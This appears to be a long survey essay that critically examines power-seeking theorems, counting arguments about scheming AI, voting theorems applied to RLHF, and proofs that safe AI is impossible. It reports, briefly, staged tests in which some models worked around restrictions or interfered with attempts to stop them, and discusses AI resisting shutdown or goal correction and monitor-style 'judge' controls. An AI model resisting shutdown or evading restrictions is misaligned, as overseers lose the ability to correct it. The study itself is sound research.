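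Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Suppose a network learns to add two single digits from 50 of the 100 possible questions. The answers run from 0 to 18, so there are 19^50 ways to answer the other 50 questions, all consistent with the training data. Fewer than one in 10^19 of these ways gets more than half of the new questions right. If we expected the network to behave like most of them, we would expect it to fail. Belrose and Pope's own example is four-digit addition, where a far smaller share of the possible ways to answer would succeed, yet real networks learned to solve problems they hadn't seen.

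Belrose and Pope's parallel defeats the inference from "most functions that fit the data have this property" to "the trained network will have it". As with Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, the missing premise is that every possibility is equally likely. The parallel doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, as Belrose and Pope acknowledge, and there may be other reasons to expect it.

Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions is a mistake, but said his own arguments had always counted either the settings of a network's weights or the programs that could produce its behaviour. This makes a large difference because many more programs can produce some functions than others.

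Suppose every program is a string of 100 bits, and the computer ignores any bits after the code ends. A rule that takes 20 bits to write leaves 80 free, so 2^80 programs compute it. A rule that takes 60 bits leaves 40 free, so only 2^40 programs compute it. If we chose a program at random, we would be about a trillion times as likely to get the shorter rule. A program for addition is much shorter than one that lists arbitrary answers, so this way of counting correctly predicts that a network will generalise. Hubinger thinks valid counting arguments of this kind exist for both deception and instrumental convergence.

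Turner replied that nobody knows how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming, and that Hubinger agrees we don't understand that space well enough. He considered the version about programs irrelevant to neural networks. That seems too dismissive, given Goldblum and colleagues' evidence that networks are biased toward simple patterns. But that bias supports Hubinger's argument only if scheming is simpler than the alternatives, which no one has shown. Hubinger's reply repairs the form of the argument, but he doesn't estimate how much of the space leads to scheming.

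Krakovna and Kramar's theorem has the same gap, since it assumes that training picks at random among the goals consistent with it. In a reply to Turner's criticisms, Krakovna agreed that this is a strong assumption that might not hold. She said she hadn't meant the result to cover language models. She still had a vague intuition that power would be useful for most of the goals such a system might have, but didn't see how to make it precise.

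### Thorstad's three objections

The philosopher David Thorstad judges the theorems by what an argument for existential risk needs to show, which is that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. It isn't enough to show that power would help agents with many different goals, or even that many agents would pursue some of it. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

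His first objection is that the theorems support a different claim, that agents tend to avoid being shut down. This is a useful answer to someone who says we could always switch off a hostile AI, but it gives us no reason to expect the AI to be hostile. To connect avoiding shutdown with hostility, Turner and colleagues have only their conjecture about agents accumulating resources. An agent could also want power in their sense for a benign purpose, such as saving the whales. The objection is less effective against people who worry mainly that an AI will resist correction. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would be a serious problem if it wouldn't let anyone fix that goal, even if it had no interest in ruling the world.

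The second objection uses an example that Thorstad calls Dreamland. Suppose a robot can either shut down or enter a room with three places where it could stay forever. If the four outcomes have different rewards, shutting down is best in a quarter of the ways to assign them. Now suppose the off state is replaced by Dreamland, a network of 97 states in which the robot does something harmless, such as counting sheep. It can move between any two of these states but can never leave Dreamland. A patient robot will settle in whichever of the 100 possible places has the highest reward, and in 97% of assignments that place is in Dreamland. The reasoning that made shutdown look unlikely would therefore also imply that nearly every robot will choose Dreamland.

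If this conclusion is right, developers could easily solve the problem by giving every AI a Dreamland. The natural objection is that an intelligent robot would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, however many there were. Thorstad has a good deal of sympathy with this objection. But if their number doesn't matter, it is hard to see why it should matter that shutdown is only one state.

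A defender of the theorems could reply that more goals depend on differences in the outside world than on differences between dreams. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and much of the theorems' appeal was that they seemed to hold without any such claim.

Thorstad's third objection is to the method of rearranging an agent's values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In 18 of the 24 ways of rearranging these numbers, one of the crimes has the highest value. Nobody would infer that Thorstad has a 75% chance of committing a crime, or that only luck has kept him from wanting to. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the share without making him any more dangerous.

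How well this carries over to AI depends on whether training shapes an AI's values as reliably as upbringing shapes most people's. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent AI could learn without much difficulty that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. He also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. The refusal is decent evidence that the model knows what people consider wrong, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the argument, treated moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions, which seems the better approach.

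The 2024 version also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. We want to know what will happen given the choices developers are likely to make, but the theorems show at most that developers need to make some choices carefully.

### Gallow's short list

Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, worked out which goals converge if we assume very little about what an AI wants. According to Thorstad, only a handful do: keeping options open, keeping one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Power over people isn't among them. Disempowering humanity might even close off options by leaving an AI with fewer agents to interact with. And an agent that tends to keep its options open won't necessarily do everything it can to secure them.

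This thesis is much weaker than Bostrom's, but it shouldn't reassure us completely. An agent that tries to keep its current goals has a reason to resist anyone who wants to change them, and developers may need to change an AI's goals if training has gone wrong.

### Tarsney's general theorem

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney tries to recover what is right about the original idea without relying on rewards at each step or a special kind of environment. His agents maximise expected utility over final outcomes. To represent ignorance about their goals, he draws their utilities from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of utilities in advance, and gives zero probability to an agent being indifferent to everything. In the simplest version, an agent gains power if it keeps all the probability distributions over outcomes it could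 already choose from and gains others.

Suppose one path leads to a choice between A and B, and another leads to a choice between A, B and C. If the agent is never indifferent between two outcomes, there is a one in three chance that it likes C best, in which case it takes the second path. Otherwise the two paths are equally good and it picks one at random. So it takes the path with more options two times in three.

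Tarsney proved that an agent with unknown goals is always more likely than not to choose whichever of two positions gives it more power in this sense. If the better position extends the agent's control in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as an increase in power too, because a living agent could normally do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead.

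Gallow had warned that if "power" just means being able to achieve your ends at no cost, it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his proofs are fairly elementary but replies that they have consequences for behaviour, because an agent that values a more powerful position will run some risk to reach it. Tarsney also accepts a more serious limitation, which is that most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. He proves that no definition of power can rank every such pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer.

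To see why, suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three at a sixth each. The table shows the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
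| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the second wants the best chance of the one good outcome. To predict which option an AI will choose, we have to know something about its goals, but the theorem is supposed to apply when we know nothing about them.

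The problem matters less if an AI could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Whatever an agent wants, it can't do better than this, and near-absolute power is almost as good, so an agent with little influence over events might take large risks to get it. But if even the strongest AI systems can't get close to absolute power, and pursuing power means giving up other things they want, the theorem will often predict nothing. Its relevance therefore depends on how powerful AI systems will become, which the mathematics doesn't show.

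Power in this sense also doesn't have to come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents who want different things and won't give way are more likely to compete for power, but he leaves the question of when they would to future work. He also doesn't argue that real AI systems have anything like random goals, so Thorstad's example of the old lady counts equally against using this theorem to predict what a particular AI will do.

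### Proof, worry and testing

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticised people who predict that power-seeking AI will inevitably destroy humanity. He said they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. More than a decade of working with AI systems had made him doubt that anyone can predict their behaviour from first principles, especially how they will generalise to new situations.

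The criticism applies to anyone who treats the theorems as a proof of catastrophe, because the proofs are rigorous but the step from them to a real AI system is still a conceptual argument. The criticism is less effective against people who think only that the risk is substantial. As Tarsney points out, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. If it is hard to predict what AI systems will do, we should also be wary of confident predictions that they will be safe. The formal work has partly answered Amodei's complaint about hidden assumptions. Because Turner and his colleagues wrote their assumptions down, critics could see which ones the results depended on.

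Researchers can also test trained models directly. In staged situations, some models have worked around restrictions or interfered with attempts to stop them, often when this helped them finish a task, while others have complied. Such tests don't depend on the theorems, because a model that refuses to stop is a problem for developers whatever share of possible reward functions would favour refusing.

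The tests don't confirm the theorems' account of real systems either. A model might avoid shutdown because developers rewarded it for finishing tasks, because it was imitating stories about AI in its training data, or because it misunderstood an instruction. The theorems would still be true if every model shut down on request. A more relevant experiment would train otherwise similar models to pursue many different goals and check whether most avoid shutdown when it would interfere with their goals.

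## Voting theorems applied to AI training, 2019 to 2026

Developers who use RLHF ask many people to compare pairs of answers, then fit a single reward function to everyone's choices. The standard method treats the raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared standard. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but people who disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion aren't all applying the same standard. The fitted reward then resolves their disagreement much as a voting rule would, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares it to a "hidden ballot box".

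### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, set Arrow's theorem aside, because an AI system might be able to compare one person's gains with another's. He relied instead on theorems about populations of different sizes. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four plausible claims conflict:

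- Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Making those happy people slightly happier, and adding people whose lives are barely worth living, doesn't make things worse.
- If we add enough people, it also isn't worse for everyone to be equally well off at a level just above that of the people we added.
- Making everybody in that large, equal population slightly happier is an improvement.

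The last three claims imply that the final population is better than the original one, which contradicts the first. Any objective that ranks all possible populations must therefore violate at least one of the claims.

Eckersley concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should have uncertain objectives, and he proved how uncertain they must be. A system that leaves some comparisons undecided must leave at least two of these four comparisons undecided, because deciding any three settles the fourth. A system could instead assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four claims, so the probabilities of violating each claim add up to at least 100%, and at least one is 25% or more.

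The proofs are sound, but they don't show that uncertainty is better than giving up one of the claims. Eckersley prefers uncertainty because there is no political agreement about which claim to give up. The system must still do something when its uncertainty leaves no clear choice, and he admits that none of the options, such as asking a supervisor or choosing at random, is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would mostly leave other agents' power alone.

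### Mishra's argument from Arrow and Sen

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to the people who give feedback in RLHF, and concluded that there is "no unique voting protocol" for aligning AI democratically. This doesn't follow, because Arrow proved only that every rule violates at least one of his conditions. One of these imperfect rules could still be the best. Mishra also recommended that developers publish the rule they use. This is good advice even without the theorem, since different rules can give different results from the same feedback.

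Mishra's other argument uses Amartya Sen's 1970 proof that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over something private. Suppose that Ann's chatbot could swear, or Ben's could, or neither. Ann hates swearing but would rather put up with it herself than let Ben enjoy it, so she ranks the options neither, Ann's, Ben's. Ben likes swearing but would like it even more if Ann had to listen to it, so he ranks them Ann's, Ben's, neither. If each has the final say over their own chatbot, "neither" must beat "Ann's", and "Ben's" must beat "neither". But they both prefer "Ann's" to "Ben's", so if the rule also respects that preference, every option loses to another.

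Mishra inferred from this that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", and that developers should build models for particular groups of users. But the conflict arises only because Ann and Ben care about each other's chatbots. A developer could let them choose their own settings. Ben's chatbot would then swear and Ann's wouldn't, though both would prefer the reverse. This seems a minor drawback of letting people decide about their own chatbots.

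### Which of Arrow's conditions apply

Arrow's theorem is most relevant when a model must give everyone the same answer to a contested question. The developer needs only a best answer, not a full ranking, but *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that a similar theorem covers this case. The condition that the rule must work for all possible preferences is often unnecessary. If people disagree only about how long an answer should be, their preferences are probably single-peaked, and majority voting works.

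Arrow's theorem matters less if a model can answer different users differently, since nobody then needs a group ranking of formal and casual styles. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, cites Arrow in support of such models but concedes that his formal conditions "do not transfer directly" to RLHF. In one of Gârbacea's examples, 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer more caveats, and a model trained on everyone's feedback suits only the 60%. This is a good reason to personalise, but Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it, because majority voting satisfies all of his conditions when there are only two options. Personalisation can't settle whether a chatbot should explain how to make a poison, since the answer affects people other than the user. Gârbacea would keep universal safety limits, but setting them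 still requires combining conflicting views.

Sen's work shows that Arrow's conditions no longer conflict if people rate answers instead of comparing them, and one person's 7 means the same as another's. People may still exaggerate to move the average rating. Conitzer and colleagues point out that taking the median would remove this incentive, as it does for a committee setting a budget. Paid evaluators who will never use the model have little reason to exaggerate, though political activists might.

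Arrow's conditions don't cover who gets to vote. According to Mishra, about half of the people who gave feedback to OpenAI were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. For a model with users worldwide, the choice of evaluators may well matter more than the choice of voting rule.

### Standard preference learning as a Borda count

Most RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person comparing two answers is more likely to choose one the further its reward exceeds the other's. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when people disagree, fitting this model ranks answers by Borda count, the share of people who prefer an answer to another, averaged over all the other answers.

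Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40 people rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A is the first choice of a majority, but B has the highest average. If we set C's reward at 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A to B.

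This happens because the best fit makes each answer's predicted average equal to its actual average. If the two differed, changing that answer's reward would improve the fit. Answers with higher rewards have higher predicted averages, so ranking answers by reward also ranks them by actual average. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward for each answer that can vary freely.

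B may be the better choice here, since 40 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, which can be bland. C's influence is harder to defend. Everyone prefers B to C, but A would have had the higher reward if the developer hadn't included C. Near-copies of C would increase B's lead further, and language models often produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

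Many developers replace people's individual judgements with the majority's choice before fitting the model. In the example, this changes the winner, although it looks like a way to remove noise from the data. A wins both of its majority contests, so it now gets the highest reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a practical remedy. They used a public data set in which people had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and trained reward models without labels showing which criterion applied. They then tested the models on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts written to get around chatbots' safeguards. A model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness judgements. When they trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and compared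 answers by the bottom of their ranges, the 25% fell to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%. They tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

### Choosing a rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose a voting rule openly. They suggest asking several people to rank the same answers, combining the rankings with the chosen rule, and training on the result. Another proposal is to train a model to predict each person's ratings and simulate a vote by a representative sample of the public.

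In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward functions that are weighted sums of an answer's features. They proved that, with such functions, Bradley–Terry and similar training methods that appear reasonable can rank one answer above another even when everybody prefers the second.

A simplified version of their construction uses four reports:

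| Report | Words | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 990 | 1 |

Three quarters of readers like both length and footnotes, and would give up 20 words for a footnote. The rest want the shortest report. Everyone therefore prefers report 4 to report 3. But reports 1 and 2 differ only in length, so the fitted reward has to attribute much of the majority's preferences to length and less to footnotes. Under this reward, a footnote is worth less than 10 words, so report 3 ranks above report 4.

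This is a worst-case result. If each answer's reward can vary freely, Bradley–Terry never violates a unanimous preference. Real reward models fall between these two cases because developers often train the features as well as the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that later researchers extended the theorem to more flexible reward functions, but the extension doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice.

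Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that avoids the problem. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that wins the most majority contests, then fills each later place in the same way. If some possible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule chooses that ranking. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing RLHF methods.

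### How much satisfaction a method can lose

Another way to judge a training method is by how satisfied people are on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, people could have been five times as well off on average.

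They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a number β measures how strongly differences in utility affect people's choices. If β is 10, someone whose utility for one answer is 0.1 higher than for another picks the first 73% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 10 and one person in 21 gets a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer. The other 20 get 0 from A and 0.01 from every other answer. The one person almost always chooses A, while the others choose against it only slightly more than half the time, so every comparison splits about 50–50. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can distinguish A from the other answers, even though A gives five times as much utility on average. In general, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 when β is large.

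The distortion of standard RLHF lies between about β and β²/4 if nothing limits how far the model can move from the original. Nash learning reaches the minimum of β/2 by training a model to give answers that people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model. In a Condorcet cycle, it mixes the competing answers. When developers limit how far the model can move, Nash learning's guarantee still holds, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. The proof of this exponential growth relies on people comparing answers that are very different from those the original model usually gives, and whether the growth can occur without such a mismatch is an open question.

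These bounds don't measure how much real users lose, but a minority with strong preferences is realistic. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so RLHF teaches it to mention these grants less, which greatly harms the few who need them. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because they don't show how much each person cares.

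### Effects on research and on laboratories

The theorems have influenced research. Ge and colleagues list nine papers connecting social choice with RLHF that appeared between September 2023 and May 2024, while they were working on their own. Later researchers have tried to make the results more practical. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), for example, presents an algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than Bradley–Terry does, on artificial and real data.

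There is no comparable evidence about AI companies. The papers that proved and surveyed these results don't report any laboratory changing its training because of them. Even if a laboratory adopted Nash learning, that wouldn't show that the distortion theorem had persuaded it, because other researchers had proposed the method before Gölz and colleagues proved their bounds.

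## Proofs that safe or general AI is impossible, 2021 to 2026

Arrow's theorem lets developers choose which of its conditions to give up, but other theorems have led people to conclude that safe AI is impossible. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues published a proof about checking programs for harm. IMDEA Networks, the institute where one of them works, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that they had shown "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". The result they actually proved follows in a few lines from a 1936 theorem.

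### The halting problem

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

If such a checker existed, someone could write a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses the checker to test whether that program would stop if given its own code. Contrary runs for ever if the checker's answer is yes, and stops if it is no. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker is wrong either way.

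In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, no checker can determine for every program whether it has the property.

Neither theorem prevents us from proving things about a particular program. For example, we can write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Nobody knew whether that program would ever stop until November 2026, when Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis showed that it won't.

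### Checking every program for harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used Turing's theorem to show that no program can always tell whether another program will cause harm. If an instruction that harms people is added to the end of a program that can't affect the outside world, the new program causes harm only if the original one stops. A program that could always predict harm would therefore also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

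"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one way of harming people. For any given program, some situation could then lead the machine to run it, so no checker can correctly predict in every situation whether this one machine will cause harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as contained only if the control strategy stops it whenever it would cause harm and lets it act whenever it wouldn't. Suppose a guard approves a program only if it comes with a proof of safety that the guard can check line by line. If the definition of harm is right, the guard never approves a harmful program. But it also rejects many harmless programs because nobody has found a proof for them, so it fails to contain the machine by this definition, even though most people would call the arrangement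 safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checks are possible, with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Their theorem doesn't show that any of the errors must be dangerous. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states a similar limit more carefully: no algorithm can certify highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably all at once, though one can stay infallible by giving up completeness.

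*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further than Alfonseca and colleagues did, inferring from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that powerful enough AI models "will exhibit irreducible and unpredictable behavior". But a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and we can still predict what it will do when somebody opens the calculator.

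### Building systems that can be checked

A month after the paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge complained in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that many popular summaries had presented the paper as a proof that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. If that were right, formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, would have little point, yet researchers have verified a whole operating system. Engineers need to understand the programs they build, not every possible program. CSER compared this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

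Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answered that engineers could design an AI without this ability, and that solving the problems people care about doesn't require it. Alfonseca and colleagues doubted that an AI with such restrictions could help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

CSER is right about what the theorem implies, but its advice has become harder to follow because developers now let AI agents write and run their own code, which makes the agents much more useful. Developers could require every program to stop after a fixed number of steps. They could then check what a program does on a given input by running it in isolation, but checking all the inputs it might receive would be harder.

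Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, developed the same reply in more detail. They accept that no checker can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they argue that developers can build an unlimited number of systems that are safe by construction if they start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety.

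A standard neural network does a fixed amount of calculation on each input, so it always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, one can in principle check its output for all 2^L of them, which makes alignment decidable. But nobody could carry out this procedure even for inputs of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of English, because it would take more than 10^301 checks.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a "judge" program that checks each output as the system produces it and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. They also recommend limiting how many steps an agent can take, since a network that always stops may run forever if someone puts it in a loop.

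This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want. The guarantee covers real harm only if the judge can recognise that harm from the output. A preprint of the same work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), notes that making an AI halt only makes its alignment decidable, so the AI could still be misaligned.

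### A survey of impossibility results

In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy collected more than forty supposed limits and sorted them by how they arise. They classed Rice's theorem as a limit on deduction, the no-free-lunch theorems as limits on induction, and Arrow's theorem as a trade-off. They put Armstrong and Mindermann's result about inferring preferences under indistinguishability, where different causes produce the same data. The last category covers tasks that are possible in principle but would take too long.

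The survey is useful partly because it records which limits have been proved. It lists Goodhart's law as unproved and describes several other results as lacking rigour or needing strict assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits on deduction "deny 100%-guarantees for security". This is correct if it means no single method can guarantee the safety of every system, but those limits don't rule out a guarantee for a system built to have one.

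One of the weaker results is an earlier argument by Yampolskiy that people can't control advanced AI. It uses orders such as "Disobey!", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. The survey points out that this shows only that perfect control is impossible when an agent takes orders literally, and that the same proof applies to controlling other people, or even oneself. Alfonseca made a similar comparison when he extended his own conclusion to human-level AI, asking whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances (Yuan 2021, reporting for the technology site Synced). That isn't possible, but societies have many ways to make people less dangerous without predicting everything they will do.

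### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning the time required grows far too quickly as the problem gets larger. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future would be "at best decoys".

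Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect samples of situations and of how people behaved in them. Dr Ingenia must find a program of limited size that responds to new situations as a person might, at least slightly more often than chance. The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, we get samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and a promise that either some small program predicts the labels perfectly or no small program does appreciably better than guessing. We must work out which is true. A method that always completed Dr Ingenia's task would also solve this problem, because we could run it on the samples and test whether the program it found beats chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no fast method can always complete the task.

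*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in the proof. The proof requires a learning method that works on samples from any source that a fast program could imitate. Dr Ingenia needs only a method that works on human behaviour, which is a single source with a great deal of structure. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some source of data, but that source need not be human behaviour.

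Guerzhoy also points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "photographs and their labels" would leave the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, although neural networks do this well. It would even show that computers can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

This rebuttal is convincing. Like Wolpert's theorem, the proof leaves out inductive bias. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human-like AI is possible, and suggests that a better proof would need a precise definition of "human-like". The formal task requires only performance slightly above chance, and language models predict what people will write next far better than that, though they don't behave like people in every respect.

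### Two hardness hypotheses that failed

Unlike Turing's theorem, intractability proofs also depend on unproven assumptions. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable only if there is no fast method for a large family of problems known as NP, and researchers usually assume there isn't one. Many other results about hard problems depend on more specific assumptions, two of which turned out to be false in October 2026.

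The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could get the exponent below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points on a map of n points, and the corresponding hypothesis was that the exponent couldn't go below 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP…* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

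The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, before counting the extra work of a complicated method. The result matters more for theory, because researchers had used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems had no faster solution. For example, they had proved that if 3SUM needs about n² steps, so does checking whether any three of n points lie on a line. That proof is still correct, but its premise is now false, so it gives us no reason to think the geometry problem needs n² steps. A weaker hypothesis about 3SUM could still support a slightly weaker conclusion.

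The refutations don't affect the assumption about NP, since both problems already had methods that count as fast under that assumption. But anyone who cites a hardness result as proof that AI can't do something should say which assumptions the result needs and how strong the evidence for them is.

### Two theorems about false answers

A language model "hallucinates" when it makes a false statement that sounds plausible. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argued that no model can avoid this entirely.

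The proof uses the same kind of argument as Turing's. It puts all possible language models in one ordered list and all possible questions in another. The correct answer to the first question is defined to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second is defined to differ from the first two models' answers, and so on. The tenth model is then wrong about the tenth question and every later one. Since every model is somewhere on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

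The proof is valid, but its "correct answers" are constructed only to contradict the models, so it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about medicine or French history. It also counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", a reply that most people who complain about hallucinations would be happy with.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a more informative result about base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had further training such as RLHF. A base model's rate of false answers is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling true answers from plausible false ones.

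Birthdays are a good example because nobody can work one out from other facts. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once. There is then also about a 20% chance that the next birthday someone asks about never appeared in the text, by an estimate that goes back to Turing. The model can only guess such a date, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays.

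The bound assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the training text. A model that answers only when it knows the answer, and otherwise says "I don't know", breaks this assumption and need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a database combined with a calculator, which answers a fixed set of questions and arithmetic problems and declines everything else. They therefore try to explain why later training doesn't teach models to decline more often.

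"Why Language Models Hallucinate" blames the tests that developers use to compare models for rewarding guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that is 25% sure of an answer scores better on average by guessing. The paper proposes putting a confidence threshold in the instructions. For example, a test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% sure, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing with 25% confidence then loses 2 points on average, while answering with 80% confidence gains 0.2.

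This advice doesn't depend on the theorem, because the incentive to guess follows from the scoring rule. But the theorem helps explain where false answers come from, and its assumptions indicate what a model would have to do to avoid them. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), tries to use impossibility results in a similar way. It estimates from a model's size how many reasoning steps the model can carry out before its accuracy collapses, between 19 and 31 for the twelve designs tested, and argues that systems with external tools do better beyond that point.

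### From theorems to whole research fields

In 2025 an opinion piece in Scientific American called alignment "a fool's errand". Two technical papers from the same year claimed to prove this mathematically.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) begins with a supposed paradox. Yao argues that we use machine learning because we can't write down all the rules for a task, but that teaching a model a safety rule would require a complete set of examples, which we could produce only if we had already written down the rule. The same argument would show that no program can learn to recognise cats. Yao could reply that cat recognisers make mistakes, whereas safety has to be perfect. But the paper concludes that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical", and engineers accept a very small chance of disaster even in safety-critical systems such as aircraft.

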